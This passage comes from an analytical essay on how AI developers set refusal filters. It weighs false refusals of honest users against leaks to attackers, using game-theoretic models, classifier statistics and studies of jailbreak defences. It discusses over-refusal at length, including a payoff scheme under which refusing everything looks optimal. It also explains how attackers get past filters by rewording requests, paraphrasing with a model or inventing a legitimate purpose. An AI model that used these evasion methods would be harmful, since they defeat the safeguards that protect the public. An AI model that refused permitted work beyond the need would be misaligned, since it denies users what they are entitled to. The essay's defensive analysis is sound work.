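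When the traffic changes, a fixed cap also implies a different trade-off between false refusals and leaks, even if the developer's view of the harm of a leak stays the same. Suppose the number of attackers doubles to 40 in 1,000. A developer who allows one leak now has to use the 40 per cent setting, which adds 240 false refusals for each leak it prevents beyond the 20 per cent setting. A developer who caps false refusals at 5 per cent stays at that setting, although it could now prevent leaks for 51 false refusals each. A developer using the weighted sum with H/v = 100 would move from the 5 per cent setting to the 20 per cent setting.

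### The Safety Game

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Safety Game*, put a cap and a price into one formula. Their system takes several candidate replies to a prompt, including a safe fallback such as a refusal, and chooses between them. Let M_i be how much more helpful reply i is than the fallback, Δ_i how much riskier it is, and π_i the probability that the system gives it. With a risk budget of T, the system solves

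maximise Σ π_i M_i subject to Σ π_i Δ_i ≤ T.

They derive this rule from a zero-sum game:

max over π, min over 0 ≤ μ ≤ β, of Σ π_i M_i − μ(Σ π_i Δ_i − T).

The smallest value comes from μ = 0 when the mixture of replies is within the risk budget, so there is no penalty. If the mixture is over budget, it comes from μ = β, and each unit of excess risk subtracts β units of helpfulness. The developer therefore sets both the risk budget, T, and the penalty for each unit of risk above it, β. When β is high enough, going over budget is never worthwhile, and the game reduces to the capped problem.

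The opponent in this game is the multiplier μ, which only sets the size of the penalty. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh interpret μ as the model's own control over how often a safety check applies, but in the formula it works against the model. In either reading, no player chooses a prompt. The Safety Game therefore caps leakage for one prompt at a time and does not model an attacker who rewords requests.

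The cap applies to the average risk of the mixture, so the system can sometimes give a borderline reply if safer ones balance it. A filter that rejects every reply above a risk threshold cannot do this. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh compared the two on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe instructions with 16 ready-made replies each, using the same risk scores for both. The Safety Game chose a safe reply for 419 instructions and the best threshold filter for 338. However, the benchmark counts refusals as safe, so a system that always refused would score 440. In a separate test on ordinary instructions, the method did not refuse more than its rivals.

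The guarantee depends on how accurate the risk scores are. If every score is within ε of the truth, the system can keep to the real budget by using T − 2ε, because each Δ_i is a difference between two scores. Having a model rate its own replies sometimes gave poor results. Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest of the five models tested, chose harmful replies to SORRY-Bench instructions about 42 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for the best alternative method.

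Averaging these scores causes a further problem, because the model's rating of its own reply is the logarithm of a probability. Suppose the model rates its fallback as 1 per cent likely to be harmful. It then chooses with equal chance between two other replies, one rated 50 per cent likely to be harmful and the other 0.01 per cent. The average of the logarithms corresponds to 0.7 per cent, so the mixture counts as safer than the fallback, even though its actual probability of harm is 25 per cent if the ratings are right.

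Nguyen and Tran-Thanh choose T by trying values on a small sample of each task, and they say that how to choose it without this tuning is an open problem. Their method enforces a budget, but the developer still needs a reason to choose one budget over another.

### What the price should include

The loss from a false refusal is the difference in value between the answer an honest user wanted and whatever they get instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a system in which a flagged biology question goes from Claude Fable 5 to Opus 5, a less capable model. A patient asking about a lab result may lose little, while a drug developer may lose most of the answer's value.

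Some users leave after a refusal. Suppose that one refused user in 50 gives up on the model and would otherwise have received 50 more answers worth 1 each. Each false refusal then loses another 1 in value on average, which doubles v to 2. The company bears this loss, but society loses less if the user gets equally good answers from a competitor.

Users may also leave because they stop trusting the developer. After complaints about restrictions on using Fable 5 to develop advanced language models, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make them visible, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". A user who doesn't know about a restriction may blame the model for a poor answer, or rely on that answer when a better one was available elsewhere.

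Refusing a defender can also leave people exposed to harm. Suppose one honest user in 100 is a security engineer who would use the answer to prevent an attack with a harm of 100. That adds another 1 to the average value of answering an honest user. With both adjustments, v is 3, and the total loss is 347 at the 5 per cent setting and 648 at the 20 per cent setting. The 5 per cent setting is now clearly better, whereas the two were almost equal before.

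H counts only the harm that an answer adds, so it is lower when attackers have substitutes. If an attacker could get the same help from another model four times out of five, H would fall from 100 to 20. With v at 3, the loss would then be 187 at the 5 per cent setting and 189 at the 1 per cent setting. These adjustments, none of which is extreme, could therefore move the developer from being nearly indifferent between 5 and 20 per cent to being nearly indifferent between 1 and 5 per cent.

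If every developer accepts the argument from substitutes and answers because attackers could go to the others, attackers can get help everywhere, even though the developers could have prevented this by refusing together. The discount for substitutes disappears when one model is far ahead. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious user biological capabilities that were not available anywhere else.

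### Five dimensions for cybersecurity requests

Cybersecurity developers rarely have figures for v and H. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* replaces them with ratings on five scales. Experts rated a collection of prompts, ignoring the users' stated purposes. Whenever two similar prompts seemed to deserve different decisions but had the same ratings, the researchers revised the scales.

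| Dimension | What the reviewer rates | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack's work the answer would do | None to nearly all (4 levels) |
| Offensive risk | How likely and how severe the harm would be if the user were an attacker | Negligible to catastrophic (5 levels) |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer shows | Non-expert to expert (4 levels) |
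| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve the user's security | Negligible to essential (4 levels) |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users make such a request | Almost never to routinely (5 levels) |

The first and third ratings together estimate how much an answer raises an attacker's chance of success. Combined with offensive risk, they give something close to H. Defensive benefit and frequency together estimate how much honest users would lose from a refusal. Technical complexity affects both sides of the decision, because an answer that takes years of experience to produce is more useful to inexperienced attackers and defenders alike.

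The scales can separate requests that look alike. For example, one request is to make software start automatically on a Windows computer, and another is to do the same on a Cisco network device. Three established frameworks for describing attacks put both in the same category, but on the new scales the Cisco request is riskier, needs more expertise and is less common among honest users.

The framework counts defensive value across all users but assesses offensive use one answer at a time, because a few capable attackers do most of the damage. It therefore omits the share of attackers, which the break-even rule needs. The researchers suggest later adding a rating for how often illegitimate users make a request, and say that the ratio of offensive to defensive use may matter more than defensive use alone.

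The scales do not specify how much defensive benefit justifies a given offensive risk either. The developer has to decide whether the model should answer requests with each of the 1,600 possible combinations of ratings. In the strictest of the researchers' sample policies, the model answers only if offensive risk is low and defensive benefit is at least moderate, so no defensive benefit is large enough to justify an answer when the risk is above low. Read literally, the policy would also have the model refuse to convert image files from one format to another, because the defensive benefit is negligible, though the researchers presumably intend it only for cybersecurity. They also offer more permissive policies, and recommend none of them, because they think the choice depends on how much risk an organisation will tolerate.

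### Do models that refuse more leak less?

The filter example assumes that a developer can reduce leakage only by refusing more honest users. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) report a result that seems to contradict this. They tested 21 models with publicly available weights on four English-language benchmarks and collected more than 7.1 million replies. Two of the tested models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, labelled each reply as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. Al Hasan and Biswas then calculated how often each model refused benign prompts and how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful ones.

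The rate of refusing benign prompts and the rate of answering harmful ones unsafely had a correlation of −0.032, which is indistinguishable from zero. On OR-Bench, DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26 per cent of benign prompts but answered 29.71 per cent of harmful ones unsafely, while Llama-3-8B refused 11.12 per cent and answered 0.30 per cent unsafely. These two models fit a trade-off, but others do not. Qwen-2.5-7B had low rates of both errors (0.80 and 0.16 per cent), and Airavata-7B had high rates of both (40.70 and 11.70 per cent).

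Airavata has a large effect on the correlation because it refused almost four times as many benign OR-Bench prompts as any other model. Without it, the correlation in the published OR-Bench results is about −0.4. This suggests a moderate trade-off, but with so few models it could be due to chance.

Errors in judging the replies may also hide a relationship. The two judges agreed closely on how often each model refused benign prompts (correlation 0.99), but much less on unsafe answers (0.36). For Llama-3.1-8B on one benchmark, one judge found ten times as many unsafe answers as the other. Al Hasan and Biswas report that a human checked 50 replies on which the judges disagreed, and sided with one judge 47 times and the other 41 times. Both counts can't be right if the judges disagreed on all 50, so the check is weak evidence for either judge.

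Even if the true correlation between models were zero, each model could still have a trade-off between false refusals and leakage. Suppose a second developer has a worse filter than the one in the invented example. It catches 70 per cent of attackers when it refuses 20 per cent of honest users, and 90 per cent when it refuses half of them. If the first developer uses its 5 per cent setting and the second its 20 per cent setting, the second developer's model refuses more honest users and also leaks to more attackers, 30 per cent against 10. Yet each developer would have to refuse more honest users to reduce its own leakage. Measuring the trade-off would require varying one system's threshold while keeping everything else the same, which the audit did not do.

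The audit shows that a high refusal rate is poor evidence of safety, and that some developers could reduce both errors by building a better model. But its benchmarks label each prompt as benign or harmful, so these findings may not apply to dual-use requests.

### The settings Anthropic chose

Anthropic has published refusal rates for several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers. These filters monitor users' prompts and the model's replies, mainly to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

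| System | Refusal rate | Measured on |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype (2025) | About 44% | Claude.ai traffic |
| Improved version with the same rules (2025) | About 1.74% | Claude.ai traffic |
| Version for chemical weapons (2025) | 0.38 percentage points more than without the filter | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026) | 0.05% | One month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic |

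Most of the fall from 44 to 1.74 per cent came from a better filter, rather than from a decision by Anthropic to tolerate more leakage. On a sample of the attacks that people had tried against the prototype, the improved version leaked less while refusing far fewer users, though nobody had yet designed attacks specifically against it.

The version for chemical weapons would refuse about 3,800 more conversations per million. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first generation of filters reduced the success rate of test jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. If ten conversations in a million came from attackers using such jailbreaks, the filter would prevent about eight leaks, with roughly 470 false refusals for each. That is a low number if a leak could contribute to a chemical attack. The prototype would have refused 440,000 conversations per million to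 prevent at most ten leaks, or at least 44,000 refusals per leak. Sharma and colleagues called its refusal rate impractical.

Anthropic describes the 2026 system's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent as an 87 per cent drop from the original system's 0.38 per cent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a filter of the older design with recalibrated thresholds refuses only 0.073 per cent of queries, so the new design lowers the rate by about a third. An intermediate version refused even fewer queries than the final one, 0.036 per cent. People trying to break the systems found five serious weaknesses in the intermediate version in 569,000 attempts, and one in the final version in 198,000. The final version's extra refusals may have made it safer, but these counts are too small to be sure.

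Anthropic accepted many more false refusals with Claude Fable 5. It launched the model in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked, explaining that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. The company says that without this broad filter it would have delayed the general release by weeks or months, and honest users in every field would have had to wait. In August it introduced a more precise classifier that cut the number of biology queries going to the weaker model by about 85 per cent.

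When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that less than 5 per cent of sessions on average set off any of the model's safeguards. This figure is not comparable with those in the table, because one session can contain many queries and the safeguards cover more subjects, including cybersecurity. When it later redeployed the model, Anthropic acknowledged that a new classifier would flag more harmless coding and debugging requests. For Fable 5.1, which has stronger cyber capabilities, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin and said that it would continue to block some benign uses. The weighted sum supports the same choice, since greater capability raises H and so makes more false refusals worth accepting. But it would also raise v if honest users gained as much from the new capabilities as attackers did.

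### Who bears the false refusals

With a single weight, every false refusal counts the same, no matter who is refused. In the invented example, the 5 per cent setting refuses 49 of the 980 honest users. If 98 of those users are security engineers and all 49 refusals fall on them, half of the engineers get no answer and no other honest user is refused. The total loss is still 249, the same as if the refusals were spread evenly across all honest users.

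Published refusal rates can also understate how often people in some fields are refused. A rate of 0.05 per cent is an average over all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons. If 1 per cent of queries concerned chemistry or biology and all the refusals fell on those, 5 per cent of them would be refused. Sharma and colleagues found a larger increase in false refusals for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic. Even after the August update, Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

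The rate of false refusals can also depend on which group a prompt mentions. On ToxiGen, a benchmark of statements about social groups, Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61 per cent of benign prompts overall, but 16.32 per cent of those mentioning Jewish people and 11.52 per cent of those mentioning Latino people. Another model in their audit refused a user who had written only that they were proud to be Jewish.

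A developer can include these differences by giving each group g its own value and counting its false refusals separately:

minimise Σ v_g F_g + HL.

The developer can instead set a separate cap for each group, which implies a separate price for each. A cap of 5 per cent on refusals of security engineers would rule out the filter that turned half of them away, even though its overall rate is also 5 per cent. The people whom an attacker would harm may never use the model, so under either method their losses count only through the value that the developer chooses for H.

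## Committing to a policy when attackers reword their requests

In the invented example, the filter's 5 per cent setting caught 90 per cent of attackers, but only because they did not react to it. Once attackers learn which wording the filter flags, many can reword their requests to seem less suspicious. The developer therefore needs the setting that works best after attackers have responded, which makes this a Stackelberg game with the developer as leader.

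### The threshold game

Suppose the filter gives each request a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and the model refuses any request that scores above a threshold t, so a lower t is stricter. Attackers know t, and each one decides whether to reword his request. Getting the answer adds g to his payoff, and each point he removes from the score subtracts c, through extra effort or a less useful answer. Honest users don't reword their requests.

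The developer can solve the game by starting from the attacker's decision. If a request originally scores s, the attacker has to remove s − t points, at a cost of c(s − t). He does so if this is no more than g, which means that

s ≤ t + g/c.

The ratio g/c is the number of points he can afford to remove. Call this his reach, r. The filter then stops only the attackers who started above t + r, but it still refuses every honest user who scores above t. With n_h honest users and n_a attackers, the developer's loss is

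v n_h P_h(s > t) + H n_a P_a(s ≤ t + r),

where P_h and P_a are the shares of honest users and attackers whose original scores fall in the range shown. The developer chooses the t that makes this loss smallest.

The example has 980 honest users and 20 attackers, with v = 1 and H = 100. The four filter settings are thresholds of 60, 45, 35 and 20, and every attacker has a reach of 30 points.

| Threshold | Honest users refused | Attackers stopped after rewording | Leaks | Total loss |
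|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1% | 10% | 18 | 1,810 |
| 45 | 5% | 30% | 14 | 1,449 |
| 35 | 20% | 55% | 9 | 1,096 |
| 20 | 40% | 80% | 4 | 792 |
| Refuse everyone | 100% | 100% | 0 | 980 |

At a threshold of 45, an attacker whose request scored 70 removes 25 points and gets his answer. An attacker whose request scored 80 would have to remove 35, so he gives up. The filter stops only the 30 per cent of attackers whose requests first scored above 75.

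When attackers reword their requests, the best setting refuses 40 per cent of honest users instead of 5 per cent. The developer then loses 792, compared with 980 for having no filter and refusing everyone. A developer who ignored the rewording and kept the 5 per cent setting would lose 1,449, which is worse than refusing everyone.

Rewording makes the filter less effective, but the developer should use it more aggressively because lowering the threshold now stops more additional attackers. Without rewording, lowering it from 35 to 20 stops only the 2 per cent of attackers who score between those numbers, and causes 490 false refusals per leak prevented. With rewording, the same change stops the quarter of attackers whose original requests scored between 50 and 65. It then causes 39 false refusals per leak prevented, well below the 100 that the developer is willing to accept.

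Refusing the remaining 588 honest users would prevent the last four leaks, at 147 false refusals each. If a leak does more than 147 times as much harm as a false refusal, the developer should refuse everyone.

### What happens as rewording gets cheaper

A lower cost per point gives attackers a longer reach. The table shows the best available policy at each of four reaches, with the rest of the example unchanged.

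| Points an attacker can afford to remove | Best policy | Honest users refused | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Threshold of 45 | 5% | 249 |
| 10 | Threshold of 35 | 20% | 396 |
| 30 | Threshold of 20 | 40% | 792 |
| 40 | Refuse everyone | 100% | 980 |

With a reach of 10 points, a threshold of 35 stops the 90 per cent of attackers who started above 45. With a reach of 40, even a threshold of 20 stops only the 60 per cent who started above 60. The resulting eight leaks and 392 false refusals give a loss of 1,192, so refusing everyone is better.

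If rewording takes no effort, every attacker can get below any threshold that lets anyone through. The score then can't distinguish attackers from other users, and any false refusals it causes don't stop any attackers. The developer should therefore return to the break-even rule. With 20 attackers in 1,000, it should refuse everyone, but with nine or fewer it should answer everyone, which would reduce false refusals to zero. When attackers are rare, easier rewording therefore raises false refusals only until the developer does better by abandoning the filter.

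### Spam, loans and strategic classification

The threshold game is a simple case of strategic classification, the study of decision rules when people can change the features a rule measures to influence its decision. Spam filtering is one of its older applications. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) models the filter as the leader and everyone who sends email, honest or not, as a single follower. The follower's penalty for altering a message grows with the square of the distance between the old and new versions, measured by the words they contain.

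With the smallest penalty for rewording that they tried, the model predicted that senders would add an average of 14.6 words to each spam message and delete 17.6. With the largest penalty, 256 times as great, it predicted fewer than one of each. Legitimate messages hardly changed even with the smallest penalty (1.4 additions and 1.6 deletions), although all senders faced the same penalty. A filter that works well already lets most legitimate mail through, so honest senders have little to gain from rewording.

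Brückner and Scheffer also trained filters on old emails and tested them on later ones from four collections. Their best Stackelberg filter was significantly better than logistic regression, a standard method that ignores adaptation, in 57 comparisons and significantly worse in 5. It also beat a filter designed for a zero-sum opponent by 48 to 9, which suggests that spammers were not simply trying to do the most damage. Against a filter based on Nash equilibrium, it won by only 16 to 14. These results show that anticipating changes in spam helps. But the senders wrote these emails without seeing the new filters, so the test does not show how the filters would fare against spammers who adapted to them.

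*Strategic Classification* (2015) gives a more general version of the game. One player, the Jury, publishes a classifier, and the other, the Contestant, alters the cases to be classified. In the full-information version, the Jury knows the cost of each alteration, how common each kind of case is and what the right decisions are. In a second version, it knows only the costs and has to learn the rest from labelled examples. Finding the best classifier is computationally intractable in general, according to *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026). But for a natural class of costs, the Jury can get arbitrarily close to its best possible result, even in the second version.

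The condition that makes the problem easier is separability. As *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024) states it, the cost of changing case x into case z has the form

max(b(z) − a(x), 0).

The cost therefore depends on one number for the starting point and another for the destination. The threshold game meets this condition, because the attacker's cost is c times the drop from the old score to the new one, or zero if the score does not drop.

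### The burden on honest users

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) examines how such rules affect people who deserve a favourable decision. In its model, a lender or other institution accepts people whose estimated chance of a good outcome, such as repaying a loan, is above a threshold. Everyone can pay to look better, whether or not they deserve acceptance. The social burden is the average cost a deserving person would have to pay to qualify.

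Milli and colleagues prove that the Stackelberg threshold is at least as strict as the one that would be best if nobody adapted, and that the social burden never falls as the threshold becomes stricter. If the institution makes more accurate decisions than the threshold that ignores adaptation would allow, deserving people bear a higher burden. The paper argues that institutions should often choose a threshold between the two. The developer's loss in the refusal game already includes some of this burden, since it includes a loss of v for each false refusal.

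In their model, unlike the refusal example, deserving people can adapt too. If honest users could also remove up to 30 points, with effort that offset an evenly rising share of the answer's value, up to the full value of 1, the developer could set the threshold at 15. Everyone who started at 45 or below would reword if necessary and get an answer, so the filter would again refuse 5 per cent of honest users and stop 90 per cent of attackers. The loss from false refusals and leaks would be 249, as it was before anyone adapted. But at least 343 honest users would have to reword their requests, and their effort would add at least 131 to the loss. The total could still be much lower than the loss of 792 when only attackers reword.

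Telling honest users what the filter flags would therefore help, and in this model it would reveal nothing new to attackers, who already know. A real developer has to weigh that benefit against teaching attackers something they have not yet discovered.

The burden also falls unevenly. If changing the same features takes one group κ times as much effort as another, and the groups are otherwise alike, the gap between their burdens is (κ − 1) times the smaller burden and cannot shrink as the threshold becomes stricter. A gap can also arise when the same changes take both groups equal effort but the groups start from different positions. In data on 301,536 US credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did, so a stricter threshold would widen the gap between them. Security engineers are in a similar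 position with a refusal filter if their ordinary vocabulary resembles attackers' vocabulary.

A better classifier can reduce the conflict between accuracy and social burden. In the experiments in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026), social burden was generally highest for models of moderate accuracy and consistently lower for the most accurate ones. This is compatible with the theorem, which compares thresholds when the information about each person stays the same.

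### Which assumptions fail for language

To solve the threshold game, a developer needs to know c, the cost of rewording a request, and it is hard to see how to measure it. It also changes over time. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to share ways of gaming Amazon's book recommendations. Attackers can share wording in the same way, so a request that took one person a long search to word may take the next almost no effort. Automated attackers, such as those in the self-play experiments, reduce c further.

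Strategic classification also tends to assume that larger improvements are harder to make. That is reasonable for a loan applicant, who may have to pay off debts to look more creditworthy. But two requests for the same information can have very different scores, and switching between them may take seconds. The number of changed words is a poor measure of the effort involved, because anyone can have a language model paraphrase a whole paragraph. An attacker can also lower his score by adding a sentence that invents a legitimate purpose.

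Other features of language make rewording less worthwhile for attackers than these models suggest. A loan applicant gets the same loan however he qualified, but a model's answer depends on how the request is worded. If an attacker disguises his request heavily, the model may give a vague answer or answer a different question. The threshold game can count this loss of useful information as part of c. A filter that also reads the model's replies raises c further, because the attacker must find wording that makes both the request and the useful answer look harmless.

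These differences make the example's numbers unreliable as predictions and suggest that reach varies widely between attackers. The developer can allow for this by averaging its loss over different values of r. If some attackers can reword freely and others hardly at all, the filter still stops some of the less capable ones, but tightening it doesn't reduce leaks to the most capable.

### Han and Zhu's game tree

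In the threshold game, each attacker can send only one message. *A Dynamic Stackelberg Game Framework for Agentic AI Defense Against LLM Jailbreaking* (Han and Zhu, 2025) models a whole conversation as a tree, where each node is the conversation so far. The attacker opens with a prompt that may be benign or the start of an attack. The language model can accept the prompt, reject it or redirect the conversation. After a redirection, the attacker can adapt and try again. The game ends after a fixed number of rounds in one of three outcomes.

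| Outcome | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 1 | −1 |
| Safe interaction | 0 | 0 |
| Jailbreak | −1 | 1 |

The solution starts from the last round. For each possible conversation, the defender considers every action available, works out the attacker's best response to it, and picks the action that leaves itself best off. The payoff from that choice becomes the value of reaching that point in the tree, and the same calculation then gives the best action one round earlier. If V(h) is the value to the defender of a conversation h, then

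V(h) = max over a of V(h, a, b*(a)),

where a is the defender's action and b*(a) is the attacker's best response. The result is a subgame-perfect Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the defender's plan is optimal from every point in the tree.

This plan makes little use of commitment. At each point the defender does what is best for it from then on, so it never has to keep a promise it would rather break. In the two-by-two game that Korzhyk and colleagues describe, by contrast, the leader gains by promising to play a move she would not otherwise choose.

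A defender earns 1 for a blocked conversation and 0 for a safe one, and the reward for blocking is the same whether the prompt is an attack or an honest question. It therefore does better to reject a benign prompt than to answer it. If rejection always leads to the blocked outcome, a defender that rejects everything earns 1 every time, the highest payoff in the game. Always refusing was one of several optimal policies in the harm-only game of La Malfa and colleagues, but here it beats any policy that ever answers safely. In a revised version of the paper, Han and Zhu use a simpler scale in which the attacker earns 1 for a jailbreak and 0 for anything else. This removes the reward for blocking benign prompts, but the defender still loses nothing by refusing them.

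The tree of possible conversations is too large to solve exactly, so Han and Zhu explore it with a rapidly-exploring random tree, an algorithm from robot motion planning. It picks a random target and extends the closest known prompt towards it, so the search gradually spreads through the space of prompts. The revised paper replaces the full equilibrium with a local condition. A point in the conversation satisfies it if the attacker's expected gain from moving to a nearby prompt is no more than a small number ε. A safe prompt surrounded by successful jailbreaks fails this test, and the paper calls its safety "fragile". But the condition limits only the average gain, so a point can satisfy it even when one of the nearby prompts would let the attacker succeed.

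Their defence, the Purple Agent, combines the roles of attacker and defender. It simulates what an attacker might try next and stores every prompt that has produced a jailbreak, either in the real conversation or in simulation. It blocks new prompts that are too similar to the stored ones. The researchers tested it on four models, with 100 queries per run and five runs per result, using a basic search and one that favours directions where earlier attacks succeeded. The table gives the average number of successful jailbreaks with and without the defence.

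| Model | Basic search | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.8 → 7.2 | 46.4 → 17.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 27.2 → 19.4 | 33.8 → 27.2 |
| Qwen-Plus | 29.4 → 7.4 | 31.0 → 18.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 26.2 → 14.2 | 36.0 → 23.4 |

The Purple Agent reduced jailbreaks in every case, though the guided search always got more attacks past it than the basic search did. On Llama, the reduction against guided search could be due to chance, because it is small relative to the variation between runs.

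These tests measure only leakage, and the researchers did not report how often the agent blocks benign queries. That omission is important because the defence blocks everything close to a known jailbreak, and an honest user with a dual-use request may well write something close to what an attacker wrote. The similarity limit works like the threshold in the filter example. Widening the blocked area forces attackers to reword more, but the agent also refuses more honest users.

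### Can a developer keep to its policy?

The Stackelberg solution assumes that the developer keeps its threshold after attackers respond, but in the filter example the developer would be tempted to raise it. At a threshold of 20, attackers who started between 20 and 50 have reworded their requests to score 20. Only honest users still score between 20 and 50, and the model refuses all of them.

This traffic does not show how attackers would respond to a new threshold, so a developer who relied on it alone would conclude that the filter was needlessly strict. Raising the threshold to 45 would appear to spare 343 honest users without letting in any more attackers, cutting the loss from 792 to 449. But attackers who started between 50 and 75, and had previously given up, would now find it worthwhile to reword. Leaks would rise from 4 to 14, and the loss would reach 1,449. The developer can avoid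 this mistake only by estimating how attackers would respond.

Milli and colleagues prove that in their game, under mild conditions, the Stackelberg threshold is also one of the institution's Nash equilibrium strategies, so the institution has no reason to change it once people have adapted. Both deserving and undeserving people adapt in their model, so a strict threshold does not leave a group of deserving people refused after the undeserving people who resembled them have changed. In the refusal game, however, when only attackers reword, the Stackelberg policy is not a Nash equilibrium, and the developer has to commit to it.

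Attackers may not know the policy, and usually have to discover it by sending trial requests. Brückner and Scheffer give this as a reason to prefer a Stackelberg model to a Nash one. A Nash strategy is safe for the filter's owner only if the opponent has no information about the filter. The Stackelberg model assumes the opponent knows the filter completely, whereas real attackers know only part of it.

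With a fixed threshold and one attempt per attacker, an attacker's misjudgment of the threshold can only help the developer. An attacker who thinks the threshold is stricter than it is may give up, while one who thinks it is more lenient may reword too little and get a refusal. If attackers can try again, their mistakes can also hurt the developer. Suppose the threshold is 45 and an attacker starts at 80, and removing the necessary 35 points would take more effort than the answer is worth to him. If he believes the threshold is 55, he removes 25 points and is refused. He can't recover that effort, but he now needs to remove only 10 more points, and the answer is worth that much. He continues and gets the answer, whereas he wouldn't have tried if he had known the threshold.

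### Random policies and imperfect observation

Random policies are more fragile. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) studies followers who see only a limited number of the leader's moves and respond to the frequencies they observe. It proves that in most non-zero-sum games, a random Stackelberg commitment loses value if the follower is even slightly uncertain about it. The optimal commitment typically leaves the follower indifferent between two responses, as in the two-by-two game, so a small error in his estimate can lead him to choose the one the leader does not want.

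A refusal policy could depend on this kind of tie. Suppose that all 1,000 people want to send the same request, and the model has no score to tell them apart. An attacker gains 30 from an answer but loses 3 by preparing the request, and he can try only once. If the model refuses nine times in ten, his expected gain from trying is 30 × 0.1 = 3, which equals what he loses by preparing the request, so he does equally well by not trying. If attackers then don't try, the developer can answer 98 of the 980 honest users without leaking anything. Its loss is 882, compared with 980 for refusing everyone.

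If each attacker estimates the refusal rate from 1,000 earlier requests, almost half will see a rate below 90 per cent by chance and decide to try. One in ten of those who try gets an answer, which adds about 95 to the expected loss. This brings the loss to about 977 and removes almost all the benefit of answering some users. More observations would not help, because the chance of an estimate below 90 per cent would remain close to a half.

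The developer can fix this by refusing slightly more often. At a refusal rate of 92 per cent, only about one attacker in 100 would see a rate low enough to tempt him, and the loss would be about 903. Muthukumar and Sahai construct robust commitments similarly, by moving a short distance away from the tie. They show that this margin can shrink as the follower makes more observations, so the leader's payoff approaches the ideal Stackelberg payoff. In the refusal example, the margin reduces the number of honest users the model answers from 98 to 78.

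Zero-sum games do not have this problem, because a follower who misjudges the leader's strategy can only help her. Muthukumar and Sahai give an example in which the leader gains noticeably from the follower's uncertainty. The refusal example is not zero-sum because the attacker cares about the effort of preparing his request, and the developer relies on that effort to deter him.

While people are still learning how a new rule works, Milli and colleagues suggest starting at the threshold that ignores adaptation and moving gradually towards the Stackelberg one. In the filter example, the developer would begin by refusing 5 per cent of honest users and tighten the filter as attackers learned. This spares more honest users at first, but the developer learns that it moved too slowly only after answers have leaked. Anthropic instead started with a strict biology filter for Fable 5 and then loosened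 it, which makes more sense when a single leak could be catastrophic.

### Rewriting requests instead of refusing them

A developer might hope to avoid false refusals by rewriting dangerous requests as safe ones before the model sees them. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on this approach. The proof concerns three properties of a program that rewrites prompts: continuity, meaning that similar prompts lead to similar rewrites; leaving safe prompts unchanged; and completeness, meaning that every prompt leads to a safe output. No program can have all three if the space of prompts is connected, meaning all in one piece, and contains both safe and unsafe prompts.

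Let f(x) measure how harmful the model's output is for prompt x, and call a prompt safe if f(x) is below a limit τ. If a safe prompt is changed gradually until it becomes unsafe, and f changes smoothly, there must be a first prompt z along the way where f(z) = τ. The program leaves every prompt before z unchanged, because they are all safe. By continuity, it must leave z unchanged too. The harm at z is therefore exactly τ, which is not below the limit, so the program is not complete.

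This basic theorem guarantees only one prompt at the limit, and Bhatt and colleagues note that the result has no practical importance if the model's behaviour there is a polite refusal. To show that clearly unsafe prompts get through, they need a further condition. Suppose the program can stretch the distance between two prompts by a factor of at most K, and that its rewrites change the harm score by at most ℓ per unit of distance moved. Since the program does not move z, it can move a prompt at distance d from z by at most (K + 1)d, lowering its score by at most ℓ(K + 1)d. If the score rises from z faster than ℓ(K + 1) per unit of distance in some direction, a whole region of prompts remains unsafe after rewriting.

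The theorem depends heavily on continuity, so it does not apply to the filter in the example. That filter refuses everything above a threshold, which means two almost identical requests on either side of the threshold get opposite treatment. Bhatt and colleagues also exclude safety training, filters on the model's output, human review and systems that may reject some prompts outright.

Real prompts are strings of separate symbols, with nothing in between. The researchers argue that a continuous function can be fitted through any finite set of observations, and that the theorem then applies to the fitted function. But the problematic point z may lie between real prompts, where nobody can send it. For finite sets of prompts, they separately prove only that a complete program which leaves safe prompts unchanged must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. A program that replaced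 every dangerous prompt with one fixed harmless question would do this and would be complete.

Their experiments also show how much the theorem depends on continuity. They arranged prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo on a grid by style, filling 82 cells, of which 66 were unsafe. They then constructed a smooth rewriting rule. The theorem predicted that three particular cells would stay unsafe under this rule, and all three did. But the rule was a poor defence because it moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction of greater safety, and it left 68 cells unsafe. When they allowed a rule to jump to other cells, the number of unsafe cells fell from 55 with jumps of at most one step to none with jumps of up to eight.

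Jumping far enough to be safe also changes what the user asked for. If the program turns a detailed question into a harmless general one, an honest user who needed the details loses most of the answer's value, much as if the model had refused. The score f has the same limitation as the labels in self-play training, because it rates the prompt and not the person who sends it.

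## What an unverifiable claim of purpose is worth

An honest user may try to avoid a refusal by explaining why they are asking. A security engineer, for instance, might write that a company has authorised him to look for weaknesses in its systems. The developer usually can't check this claim, which makes it cheap talk.

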